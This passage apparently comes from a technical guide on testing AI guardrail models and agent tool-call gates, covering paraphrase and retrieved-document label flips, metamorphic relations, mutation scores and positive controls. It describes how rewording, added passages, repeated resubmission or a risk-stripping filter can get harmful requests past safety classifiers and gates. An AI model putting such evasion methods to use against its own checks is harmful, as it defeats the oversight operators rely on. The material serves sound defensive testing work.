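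In one of these cases, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. A judge labelled its behaviour unsafe under the original policy and again in three reruns, then safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. The "safe" label looks right, but moving the exception should not have changed the result.

Replacing the model can also make a guardrail less strict. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) gives results for three versions of the language model GLM on the same 100 harmful requests. GLM-5.1 stopped 89 of them, GLM-5.2 stopped 81 and GLM-5.3 stopped 88. GLM-5.2 therefore passed at least eight requests that GLM-5.1 had stopped, and more than eight if it also stopped some that GLM-5.1 had passed. Random variation could account for some of these.

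Operators can face this problem often. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the security company Sangfor deployed a guardrail model on 30 March 2026. From April to June, the company collected six kinds of threat that got past the model and trained six later versions to deal with them.

An operator who needs a guarantee while replacing one model with another can run both and take the more restrictive label. The result is always at least as restrictive as the old model's label, as with the maximum in Zhu and Wang's gate. But the operator must then run two models and accept the false alarms of both.

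### Rewording a response

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how much paraphrasing affects six guardrail models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They generated responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, then had a small language model paraphrase each response and filter out paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. Each guardrail model scored every version for safety from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more meant safe.

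One guardrail model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41 and so classified it as unsafe.

The table shows the percentage of original responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the label. The columns group the responses by their original score: up to 0.25 (confidently unsafe), between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous), and 0.75 or more (confidently safe).

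| Guardrail model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Flips are unsurprising for ambiguous responses, where a small change in score can cross the threshold. Flips in the confidently unsafe column are more worrying, because each one changes a label from "unsafe" to "safe". "Safe" labels were far more stable than "unsafe" ones. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell into the unsafe group, so the differences between models may mean little.

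These rates look high partly because a response is counted if any one of its paraphrases flips the label. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 7% chance of flipping the label, the rate for the whole set would be $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or about 52%. The rates therefore can't be compared with those from studies that count each pair separately. They are relevant to the risk from an attacker who can try several wordings and needs only one to pass.

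The flip rate within a score group can also fall without any change in the labels. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident scores, divides the log-odds of each score by a constant *T*. With *T* = 5, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.43, which moves the response from "confidently unsafe" to "ambiguous" but leaves it below 0.5. When Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling to the larger ShieldGemma model, no label changed, but the flip rate for ambiguous responses dropped from 50% to 3% because the group now contained different responses.

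If the threshold isn't 0.5, temperature scaling changes decisions. With *T* = 5, a threshold of 0.75 on the new scores lets through only texts that originally scored at least 243/244, or about 0.996. An operator who recalibrates a model and keeps the old threshold may make it much stricter without intending to.

### How training can hide the problem

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to score paraphrases more consistently. For each set of paraphrases, they computed a single target score and trained the model to move every score in the set closer to it. This method needs no human labels, but the results depend on the choice of target.

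Suppose five versions of a response get safety scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. Three are unsafe, but the mean is 0.51, so training towards the mean teaches the model to classify all five as safe. Pinneri and Louizos designed a more cautious target. When a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile, which is 0.2 here. When a few score much lower, the target is a high score, and when the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the middle.

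Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates. For ambiguous responses in the smaller models, the average rate was 3%, compared with 32% for the cautious target. But it lowered the rates by pushing scores towards safe, and in some models no responses remained in the confidently unsafe group. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by about 1%, while the cautious target raised it by 2% to 3%. A model that called everything safe would have a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate alone is not enough to judge a guardrail model.

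With the cautious target, the average flip rate across the three groups fell by about 58%. But training also moves responses between groups, which makes that average hard to interpret. Pinneri and Louizos also split the responses only at the 0.5 threshold, by the label that each original response received. Training changes some of these labels too, so the groups before and after still don't contain exactly the same responses:

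| Guardrail model | Unsafe to safe: before | After | Safe to unsafe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

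The rate of flips from unsafe to safe fell in all six models, but by about a third on average rather than 58%. The rate of flips from safe to unsafe rose in five of them. That may be a good trade for a safety checker, but a single flip rate wouldn't show the difference between the two directions.

Consistency is also weak evidence that the labels are right. Training cut the smaller ShieldGemma model's average flip rate by 81%, but its accuracy on BeaverTails rose only from 48% to 49%.

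### Harmless documents and the direction of a flip

Many chatbots look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guardrail model that checks the prompt may then receive several pages of documents along with the question. If the documents are harmless, they shouldn't change the model's verdict on the question.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding passages to a query changes how guardrails label it. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and compared the labels with and without the passages. The five guardrails were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two sizes of GPT-oss, a general-purpose OpenAI model prompted to act as a guardrail. The researchers also had the guardrails judge 54,179 responses to the queries, changing only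 whether the passages appeared in the conversation.

On average, the passages flipped 10.9% of the judgments on queries and 8.4% of those on responses. Of the flips on queries, 72% turned a right judgment into a wrong one, and the rest corrected a mistake. The responses had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 of the response flips by hand and found that 64% turned a right judgment into a wrong one.

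The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The passages changed Llama Guard 4's label on 24% of the harmful queries, and in about 90% of those cases it missed a query it had caught before.

All of these queries were harmful, so every flip for the worse was also a relaxed decision, which isn't the case for harmless queries. When she and her colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, only 33% of the flips were for the worse.

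| Queries | Flip rate | Flips from unsafe to safe | What those flips do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.9% | 72% | miss harm |
| Harmless | about 14% | 67% | correct false alarms |

The passages push labels towards "safe" about equally often for harmful and harmless queries, which makes the guardrail models less accurate on the harmful ones and more accurate on the harmless ones. On ordinary traffic, a tester can always see whether a flip went from "unsafe" to "safe", but needs a ground-truth label to know whether it made the decision worse.

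The direction of flips also matters when judging a remedy. She and colleagues rewrote the guardrail prompts to tell the models to ignore retrieved documents. This lowered the flip rate on queries for three of the five models, but the share of flips that were for the worse rose for four. If a remedy cut flips on harmful queries from 100 to 80 but raised the share for the worse from 72% to 95%, the guardrail would newly miss 76 harmful queries instead of 72, and newly catch only 4 instead of 28.

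Neither the amount of text nor its relevance explains most of the effect. A single passage caused many flips, and adding more had little further effect for most models. Random passages also caused flips, though usually fewer than relevant ones. Longer reasoning lowered the larger GPT-oss model's flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses.

Test results on one task may not carry over to another. Llama Guard 3 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on queries and the least stable on responses, while Llama Guard 4 was the reverse. An operator who replaces one with the other should therefore test the new model on both queries and responses.

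### Content moderation, from text to audio

Before most of these guardrail models existed, researchers used metamorphic testing on content moderation software, which removes abuse and spam from online platforms. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied 2,000 real messages to learn how people disguise toxic text, and derived 11 relations from them. Each relation changes a toxic message in a way that a human reader would easily see through, and requires the software to still label it toxic.

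The same group extended the idea to other media. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes OASIS, which turns toxic text into images. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes MTAM, which tests moderation of English and Chinese speech. All three projects report an "error finding rate", the share of generated cases that the software gets wrong.

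| Tool | Material | Relations | Highest rates, commercial software | Highest rate, academic models | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM (2023) | text | 11 | Google 83.9%, Huawei 82.5%, Baidu 51% | 91.2% | 0% to 5.9% |
| OASIS (2023) | text in images | 21 | up to 100% | up to 100% | 6% |
| MTAM (2025) | audio | 14 | Tencent 51.1%, Gladia 38.6%, Baidu 35.1%, AssemblyAI 18.3%, Nextdata 16.7% | 45.7% | nearly 0% |

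These are the highest rates, not averages, so they show how badly the software can do at its weakest point. The lower figures for audio don't show that moderation improved between 2023 and 2025, because the tools test different products with different changes. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 15 more recent guardrail models and found that simple changes to the input could also evade most of them.

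Every source case in these tools is toxic, so a failure always means that harmful content got through. The error finding rate therefore can't detect false alarms, even in software that blocks everything.

The retraining results are encouraging, and accuracy on the original test data held up in all three projects. But the tool that tested the retrained models also made the cases they learned from. The low rates therefore show that a model can learn to handle known disguises, but not how it would handle new ones.

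### When the rewrite is at fault

A same-label relation is sound only if the rewrite keeps the meaning that matters for the label. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports tests run with a tool called LLMORPH on question answering, sentiment analysis and two other language tasks. The relations failed in 18% of tests on average, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Bad rewrites were the most common cause of the false alarms that the researchers found by hand.

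*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports that the share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. In one bad rewrite, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", although the answer was still supposed to stay the same. A tester should therefore check a sample for each relation separately, and drop or repair the relations that mostly raise false alarms.

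None of the four tasks was safety classification, but one was similar in form. It required choosing one of three labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Comparing outputs caused many of the false alarms in tasks with free-form answers, but the researchers had no trouble with it in this task. A guardrail model's labels are just as easy to compare, so the main remaining problem is the rewrites.

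The paraphrase study has this weakness too. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, only 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this share to 92%, but the filter then found fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases.

One of the listed paraphrases replaces "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised the guardrail model's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase lets authorised people in and the original doesn't, so the different scores may have been correct. Training the model to give both the same score could teach it to ignore a real distinction.

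People can check rewrites more reliably, but this costs more. In the MTAM study, annotators confirmed that the altered recordings were still toxic. Alternatively, testers can use only changes that a program can make exactly, such as adding a harmless document after the query, but someone still has to check that the document is harmless in that context.

### Random outputs

A guardrail model can also give different labels to the same text. *Same Attack, Different Judge* sent unchanged cases to each safety judge two more times. General-purpose language models changed their verdict on 4.0% to 8.6% of the repeated cases. Llama Guard 3 never changed its verdict on the one task for which the paper reports its result. If a model changes 8% of its verdicts on unchanged inputs, a 5% change after a rewrite is not evidence that the rewrite had an effect.

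Much of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but may not eliminate it. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models as graders of answers, a temperature of zero cut the flip rate between repeated runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The remaining variation probably comes from the provider's servers, where rounding and the grouping of requests can affect the result.

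Rerunning failed tests helps separate chance failures from consistent faults. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. Only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in five runs or fewer. They conclude that randomness isn't a major concern, which is reasonable for finding faults in bulk. But 38% is a lot when the tests are used to decide whether to deploy a guardrail model. Cho and colleagues also reran only failed tests, so their results don't show how many passing tests would have failed on another run.

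Rerunning tests doesn't filter out failures caused by bad rewrites. Among the failures that the researchers checked by hand, 21% of the genuine ones occurred all ten times, compared with 46% of those caused by a bad rewrite. Rerunning a test doesn't correct a rewrite that changed the text's meaning, so someone still needs to read both texts when a failure is consistent.

### Setting a pass rule

A gate with fixed rules should pass all 96 of Zhu and Wang's hard-mutation comparisons every time. Suppose a guardrail model has a 2% chance of relaxing its decision on each of 96 independent pairs. The chance of at least one failure is

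$$1 - 0.98^{96} \approx 0.86$$

A rule that allows no failures would therefore reject this model 86% of the time and accept it the rest of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. The 86% assumes that pairs fail independently, but Zhu and Wang's 96 pairs come from only eight aligned cases, so the real figure depends on how often related pairs fail together. If all the pairs from one aligned case always failed together, the chance of rejection would be $1 - 0.98^8$, or about 15%.

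Repeating each pair reduces these chance failures. If the tester runs every pair three times and counts a failure only when at least two runs relax the decision, the chance of any failure among the 96 independent pairs drops from 86% to about 11%. But this rule can also miss a weakness. A pair whose decision relaxes in a third of all runs would still pass about 74% of the time, and an attacker who can resubmit a request would need only a few attempts. Even with a 2% chance per attempt, ten attempts give an 18% chance of success. The tester should therefore record how often each pair fails, as well as the majority result.

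The pass rule also needs a tolerance, the highest rate of relaxed decisions the operator will accept. *AgentAssay* recommends three verdicts for tests of this kind: pass, fail and inconclusive. The verdicts in the table are based on a tolerance of 5% and the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate probably lies.

| Independent pairs | Relaxed decisions | 95% interval for the true rate | Verdict |
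|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.3% | inconclusive |
| 960 | 20 | 1.4% to 3.2% | pass |
| 960 | 80 | 6.7% to 10.3% | fail |

The first two rows have the same failure rate, but only the larger test can show that the true rate is probably below 5%. Running the same 96 pairs ten times couldn't replace the larger test, because it would improve the estimates for those pairs without adding new ones.

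Small changes take many runs to detect. *AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. At a similar level of variation, the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the drop, so a 1-point drop would take about 10,000 runs per scenario. A guardrail model usually costs much less to run than an agent, which makes larger tests practical.

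Terragni suggests running the relations whenever the model or prompt changes and watching for drift in the failure rate. This works best if the tester saves the rewritten texts and gives the same pairs to the old and new versions. If the rewriting model produces new paraphrases each time, a change in the failure rate may come from the paraphrases instead of the guardrail model.

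## Which faults the checks notice

A passing test suite is evidence only about faults that would have made it fail. Testers can find out which faults those are by breaking the checker on purpose and rerunning the suite. For the tool-call gate that Zhu and Wang tested in July, much of this can be worked out without running anything, because the gate's rules and the published totals determine the result of each of the 232 metamorphic checks.

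### Six faults in one gate

Of the 232 checks, 136 compare the full gate with the looser payload-bound version, and 96 compare a hard mutation with its aligned case. The suite also has an expected decision for each of its 136 scenarios. The table shows how many failures six constructed faults would cause, assuming that each of the eight families has one case with outdated evidence, that only the freshness comparison detects the problem in those cases, and that each fault affects the full gate but not the payload-bound version.

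| Fault in the full gate | Strictness checks failed (of 136) | Hard-mutation checks failed (of 96) | Expected-outcome tests failed (of 136) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness comparison missing | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Outdated evidence leads to review, not denial | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Every contradiction leads to review, not denial | 40 | 0 | 96 |
| Gate allows five soft cases that the payload-bound version also allows | 0 | 0 | 5 |
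| Gate denies everything | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Gate allows everything | 91 | 96 | 131 |

The freshness comparison checks that an explanation refers to the current request, policy and call. Without it, an outdated explanation gets the same decision as the aligned case. In five families that decision is "allow", which violates the hard-mutation relation. In the other three, both cases go to review, so the relation holds even though the specification requires a denial. The strictness relation holds in all eight families, because the payload-bound version has no freshness comparison either.

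A gate that sent outdated explanations to review instead of denying them would pass all 232 checks, and only the expected-outcome tests would catch the error.

If the same error affected every contradiction, 40 strictness checks would fail, because the payload-bound version would still deny 40 of the hard cases. This assumes the two versions use separate code to turn comparison results into decisions. If they share that code, the error makes both looser and all 232 checks pass.

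The fault with the five soft cases lets through calls that a person should see. The existing checks would miss this fault because the full gate would only be matching the payload-bound version if it allowed those calls, and none of the 96 hard-mutation comparisons involves a soft case. Comparing each soft mutation with its aligned case would add 32 checks, five of which would fail.

A gate that denies everything also passes all 232 checks. The expected outcomes of the aligned and soft cases expose it, with 40 failures.

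A tester could make the hard-mutation relation more sensitive by requiring the decision to become stricter:

$$d(h(x)) > d(x)$$

The new relation is valid for Zhu and Wang's gate, which should deny every hard mutation and never denies an aligned case. It would detect the missing freshness comparison in all eight families. If the gate sent cases with outdated evidence to review, the relation would be violated in the three families whose aligned case already goes to review. The relation would give false alarms for a gate that may legitimately send both cases to review.

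The expected-outcome tests catch every fault in the table. The expected decisions satisfy the hard-mutation relation, so a gate that gets all 136 right must pass all 96 comparisons. The comparisons therefore can't detect any additional faults on these scenarios, but they are useful for cases that have no expected decision. For example, a tester could generate thousands of exports with different limits and destinations, add a contradiction to each, and still catch a comparison missing from the gate in every export that the gate allows.

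### Making faults by machine

Someone had to think of the six faults in the table. Program mutants, the deliberately faulty copies of a checker, give a longer and less selective list. A tool can create them by making one small change per copy, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", deleting a "not", or swapping "and" with "or". The usual measure of a suite is its mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

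An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. Suppose the gate combines two decisions with the rule "if *b* > *a*, return *b*; otherwise return *a*". Changing > to ≥ affects only the case where *a* and *b* are equal, and then both branches return the same decision. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant, so testers usually read the code around the survivors. If they leave equivalent mutants in the count, the survival rate overstates the share of real faults the suite misses.

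Jing made 50 mutants of the gate for shell commands, and the tests killed 46. The survivors are more informative than the score of 92%, because three of them point to specific missing cases:

- The gate could lose `su`, a command for switching to another user's account, from its list of privileged tools.
- When a path lies inside several nested zones, the gate could apply the rules of the outermost zone instead of the innermost.
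- The gate could stop following links when it reads which files a request declares, because no test declares a path that contains a link.

The fourth survivor ignores that a wildcard has expanded to several files. Whether the tests kill it depends on which files are on the test machine. Deleting one decoy file raised the score from 92% to 94% without any change to the gate or its tests, so Jing reports the state of the machine with each result.

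### Deleting one refusal at a time

Testers can also choose mutants that match the faults they fear most. For a safety checker, an obvious choice is to delete each statement that can cause a refusal. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this with a program that checks the evidence behind published claims about AI agents. The program either accepts a bundle of files or refuses it with a named reason, so it is structured much like a gate.

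The verifier had 112 statements that could make it refuse a bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time and, each time, ran 114 unit tests and checked that the verifier still accepted a valid bundle and refused 16 tampered ones. At least one of these checks failed for 37 of the statements, and none failed for the other 75.

Hill had written the 16 tampered bundles to prove that the verifier could reject bad evidence. On their own, they caught 10 of the 112 deletions. A deletion lets a tampered bundle through only if the deleted statement was the only one that rejected it. Each bundle can therefore detect at most one deletion, so the bundles could not have caught more than 16.

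The same limit applies to Zhu and Wang's gate, so its suite needs at least one single-contradiction case for every comparison that can cause a denial.

Hill then fixed four known defects and added a tampered bundle for each. Later, six workers wrote 75 more tests in parallel, one for each refusal that had survived deletion at the start.

| Stage | Refusal statements | Deletions caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
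| Before the fixes | 112 | 37 | 33.0% |
| After fixing four defects | 119 | 39 | 32.8% |
| After testing the refusals individually | 119 | 112 | 94.1% |

The fixes closed holes in the verifier but left the rest of it as poorly tested as before. They added seven refusal statements, and the tests covered only two of them. Of the original 112, the tests still caught 37.

The score was almost bound to jump to 112, because each new test targeted one surviving refusal and Hill then measured the tests by deleting refusals. Seventy-five tests are also much more work than four fixes. Hill couldn't know in advance whether any bundle could trigger a given refusal, and two refusals turned out to be dead code.

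A later version of the verifier got a perfect score of 143 out of 143, yet the engineer who had audited it found another kind of bad bundle that it accepted. Deleting statements can't reveal that a check is missing, and a missing check also caused one of the four original defects.

The score also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. In a trial, Hill moved four refusals into one shared function. Every test gave the same result, but the number of statements to delete fell from 143 to 140. Deleting the shared statement disables all four refusals at once, which is easier to detect than the loss of one. The score could therefore rise while the tests got worse at detecting individual faults.

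### Faults that two checkers share

Comparing two checkers' results can replace some expected outcomes, as long as a fault affects only one of the checkers. Oathpost, for example, runs each policy through two engines and gives no decision if they disagree. Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and of the helper code they share. Seven gave no usable result, and the table shows the results for the other 343.

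| Mutated code | Mutants | Engines disagreed | Error or unusable policy | Only changes to arguments differed | Only an expected outcome failed | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine in the policy language Rego | 173 | 121 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 45 |
| Engine in Python | 63 | 56 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shared helper code | 107 | 51 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 38 |
| Total | 343 | 228 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 86 |

The engines disagreed on at least one case for 66% of the mutants, and 25% survived every case. Seventeen mutants produced a disagreement in only one of the 1,539 cases.

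A disagreement can't produce a wrong "allow", but it leaves the call without a decision. By default, such a call goes ahead and raises an alert, so an operator who wants disagreements to block calls must change this setting.

The engines share helper code for tasks such as reading network addresses and file paths. A fault there can change both engines' answers in the same way, so comparing the answers doesn't reveal it. Only the expected-outcome checks caught five mutants of this code, and another 38 survived. Some of the survivors are probably equivalent mutants, but the 36% survival rate is far above the Python engine's 5%. According to Shaw, most of the Rego survivors are equivalent or would need an unusual combination of inputs to show a difference.

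The suite's original cases detected 243 of these mutants, and adding the 1,360 generated cases raised the total to only 249. The generated cases have no expected outcomes, so they can't expose a fault that changes both engines' answers in the same way. They were more useful for testing the code that passes calls to the engines, where they revealed the hook's problem with very large integers.

Oathpost's live check can also miss faults because it compares only which rules failed. It doesn't compare the instructions the service can give the caller to change a call's arguments, for example to remove an access key. Seven mutants altered only these instructions. The test suite caught them because it compares the instructions too, but the live system would have returned a decision as usual.

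### Comparing reasons as well as decisions

A fault can change a checker's reason for a decision without changing the decision, such as when a case contains two contradictions and the checker detects only one.

When Jing compared only decisions, six mutants that changed the reasons survived. Jing then added probes that also record the reason for each decision and how often each kind of reason occurs, and these caught five of the six. To check the probes, Jing tried two changes that affected only the wording of a reason, and one probe caught each. But tests that compare wording also fail when someone improves an error message. Fixed reason codes, which Zhu and Wang's gate provides, avoid most of these false alarms.

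Hill found that correct decisions can hide tests that no longer work. On Windows, a common setting changes the line endings of text files when someone copies the project, so the files no longer match their recorded fingerprints. The verifier still refused all 20 tampered bundles, and a script that checked only whether bundles were accepted or refused reported success. But for 14 of the 20, the verifier no longer gave the reason that the bundle was meant to test. The script would still have reported success if someone had deleted the check behind one of those 14 reasons.

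In Oathpost, comparing decisions alone would also miss many faults in what the service receives. Shaw made the code at three interception points drop a call's arguments before asking for a decision. This affected 217 cases. In 120 of them, the service's decision differed from its decision on the complete call. The other 97 showed the fault only in the recorded request, because the missing arguments didn't affect the decision under the current policy. An operator could later add a rule about one of those arguments and find that it has no effect.

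Dropping the destination at the network proxy gave a similar result. The recorded requests exposed the fault in all 131 cases, but the answers exposed it in only 46.

Shaw's suite flagged all 2,660 cases in which a planted fault could make a difference, across ten kinds of fault. These faults came from the suite's own self-test, so the result shows that the suite catches what its author designed it to catch. The suite noticed only 76 of 149 mutants of the code at the interception points. Of those 76, 55 produced no decision, often because they left out a required field. Eight of the other 21 showed up only in the recorded evidence.

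Some of the 73 surviving mutants are equivalent mutants, but others reveal real gaps in the suite. For example, if the MCP gateway or the network proxy stopped reporting whose authority a call is made under, the suite's original cases would still pass. Some of the generated cases do detect this fault.

### Passes without a comparison

Hill calls it a "vacuous pass" when a verifier accepts evidence without examining it, and the tools that test verifiers can fail in the same way.

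After the four defects were fixed, Hill's mutation tool at first reported that the tests caught all 119 deletions, but the real figure was 39. Two unit tests were failing before the tool deleted anything, so the suite failed for every mutant and the tool counted each failure as a catch. The tool now runs the tests on the unmodified verifier first and stops if any of them fail.

Another of Hill's scripts reported that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered bundles, although the verifier had never started. The script counted any error as a refusal.

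Jing found a vacuous pass in the test data. One rule of the command gate compares the files a request declares with the files its command affects. To test the rule, Jing ran the same cases with and without declarations, but a script had extracted each declaration from the command itself. The declared files therefore always matched the command, and the rule could never flag a mismatch. Both rounds measured the same thing, and the results didn't reveal the problem.

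Metamorphic tests have their own version of this error. The code that should add a contradiction may fail silently, perhaps because it searches for text that isn't there, and leave the follow-up case identical to the source case. In Zhu and Wang's suite, 60 of the 96 comparisons start from an allowed case. These would fail because the unchanged case would be allowed again, and the tester would investigate. The other 36 start from a reviewed case, so they would pass without testing anything. The test program should confirm that the follow-up differs from the source in the intended field.

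Mutants can become outdated in the same way when someone edits the code they are supposed to change. Jing's mutation tool records a fingerprint of the gate's source code and will not run if the code no longer matches it.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case included to show that a test can produce the opposite result. If every case in a suite should lead to denial, the control is a valid request that the checker must allow. Without it, a checker that rejects everything passes the suite. Hill's valid bundle was such a control. When a wrong file path later stopped the verifier from running, all 16 tampered bundles again appeared to fail as expected, but the valid one failed too, which exposed the mistake.

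When a search finds no violations, researchers can test the search by running it on a checker known to be faulty, where it should find some. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, describe a gate that withdraws an agent's permission when the software behind an action changes. They explored 84,608 states of a model of this gate and found no violations. The same kind of exploration found violations in six deliberately weakened versions, so the clean result for the full version is better evidence than it would be alone, at least for the kinds of weakness they tried.

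A tester also needs a run without faults, because a suite that flagged every case would have caught all 2,660 too. Shaw's suite flagged nothing when the interception points worked normally, so its alarms in the other runs came from the planted faults.

Controls are most useful when they run in the same run and on the same machine as the tests they support, because a valid request that passed last week doesn't show that the checker started today.

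### When nothing risky reaches the gate

A gate can work correctly and still protect nothing if another program removes the signs of risk from requests before they reach the gate. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) demonstrates this with a gate that adds up points for the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, the context and the agent's history. It approves requests that score up to 39, escalates those scoring 40–69 to a person, and denies the rest.

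In one possible deployment, agents sort security alerts, and a filter in front of the gate removes details to reduce noise. If those details include how sensitive a resource is and whether the agent has broken rules before, a dangerous request can look harmless. The operator sees no denials and may conclude that nothing dangerous is happening.

Fernandez measured the effect with what the paper calls the boundary activation rate, the share of requests that the gate doesn't approve:

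$$\text{BAR} = \frac{\text{escalated} + \text{denied}}{\text{all requests}}$$

In the experiment, the gate initially approved 6 of 20 requests, escalated 7 and denied 7, so the rate of requests escalated or denied was 0.70. After a simulated filter reset every risk signal to its minimum, the gate approved all 20, and the rate fell to 0.00. The gate reported no errors, because each decision was correct for the information it received.

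Fernandez then made three risky versions of each request. One was for a financial transfer involving restricted data, another added warning signs such as an outside network address, and the third gave the agent a history of denials and repeated requests. The gate denied all 60 risky versions, which shows that it could still refuse requests.

This positive control tests only the gate, because the risky requests didn't pass through the filter. To test the whole path, a tester could send a harmless request and a clearly worse version through the filter and apply the hard-mutation relation to the final decisions. If the filter strips out the difference, the gate approves both and the relation fails. Sending the same pair directly to the gate would not reveal this fault.

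The rate can also serve as an alarm in live use. In a simulation with five batches of 20 requests, the filter affected 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the requests in successive batches. It removed the signs of risk from the most dangerous requests first, so the number of requests that the gate didn't approve was 14, 9, 4, 0 and 0.

One alarm was set to go off when the refusal rate over the last 40 requests dropped below 0.10. It didn't go off until the fifth batch, one batch after the gate had stopped refusing anything. Another alarm, which compared the newer half of the last 40 requests with the older half, went off in the second batch.

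An operator can't tell from either alarm whether a harmful filter lowered the rate or agents simply made fewer risky requests. To find out, the operator has to compare what the agents asked for with what reached the gate.

### Measuring a set of relations

To judge whether a set of relations is good enough, a tester can measure the share of relations and source cases that the suite has run. A tester can also check which parts of the program behave differently on the source and follow-up cases, since a pair that takes the same path may test very little. Researchers have also measured how varied a set of relations is. None of these directly measures how many faults the relations would catch. In the seeded-fault table, for example, the suite runs all 232 checks every time, even when the gate denies everything, so the share run is the same whichever fault is present.

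A single mutation score can hide which faults a relation is good at finding. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose scoring relations separately for each kind of fault. They had language models generate mutants that break something specific to the subject, such as a physical constant or the method of calculation. Each score is the number of mutants the relations detect, divided by the number that behave differently from the original program.

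They treat a mutant as equivalent only if it gives nearly the same output as the original on 1,000 sample inputs and the same result on every relation being tested. This test is practical but can't prove that the two programs always behave alike.

Li and colleagues tried this on 12 small scientific programs with five types of relation, 60 combinations in all. When the type of relation matched the kind of fault, the average score was 0.275, so even the matched relations missed most of the mutants on average. The other combinations averaged 0.061, and 45 of the 60 combinations scored zero. The difference between the averages favours choosing relations with particular faults in mind, although it fell short of the effect size the researchers had targeted.

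They also compared their 292 mutants with 1,250 that a standard tool had produced by making small code changes. Only 15 of the 292, or about 5%, appeared in both sets. A high score on routine mutants may therefore be weak evidence that a suite catches faults that require knowledge of the subject. For example, a gate might read the record limit from the agent's explanation instead of the user's authorisation, a mistake that replacing one comparison symbol with another is unlikely to produce.

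The programs in this study calculate numbers, so the scores say nothing about how well relations would do on safety checkers. But the method of scoring carries over easily. For the eight cases with outdated evidence in Zhu and Wang's gate, the results would be:

| Fault | Strictness relation | Hard-mutation relation | Expected outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated evidence ignored | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
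| Outdated evidence sent to review | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

These figures are shares of cases, while a mutation score counts killed mutants. One failure is enough to kill a mutant, so the hard-mutation relation kills the one that ignores outdated evidence. The breakdown by case also shows that the relation would miss this fault if the suite contained only the three families whose aligned case goes to review.

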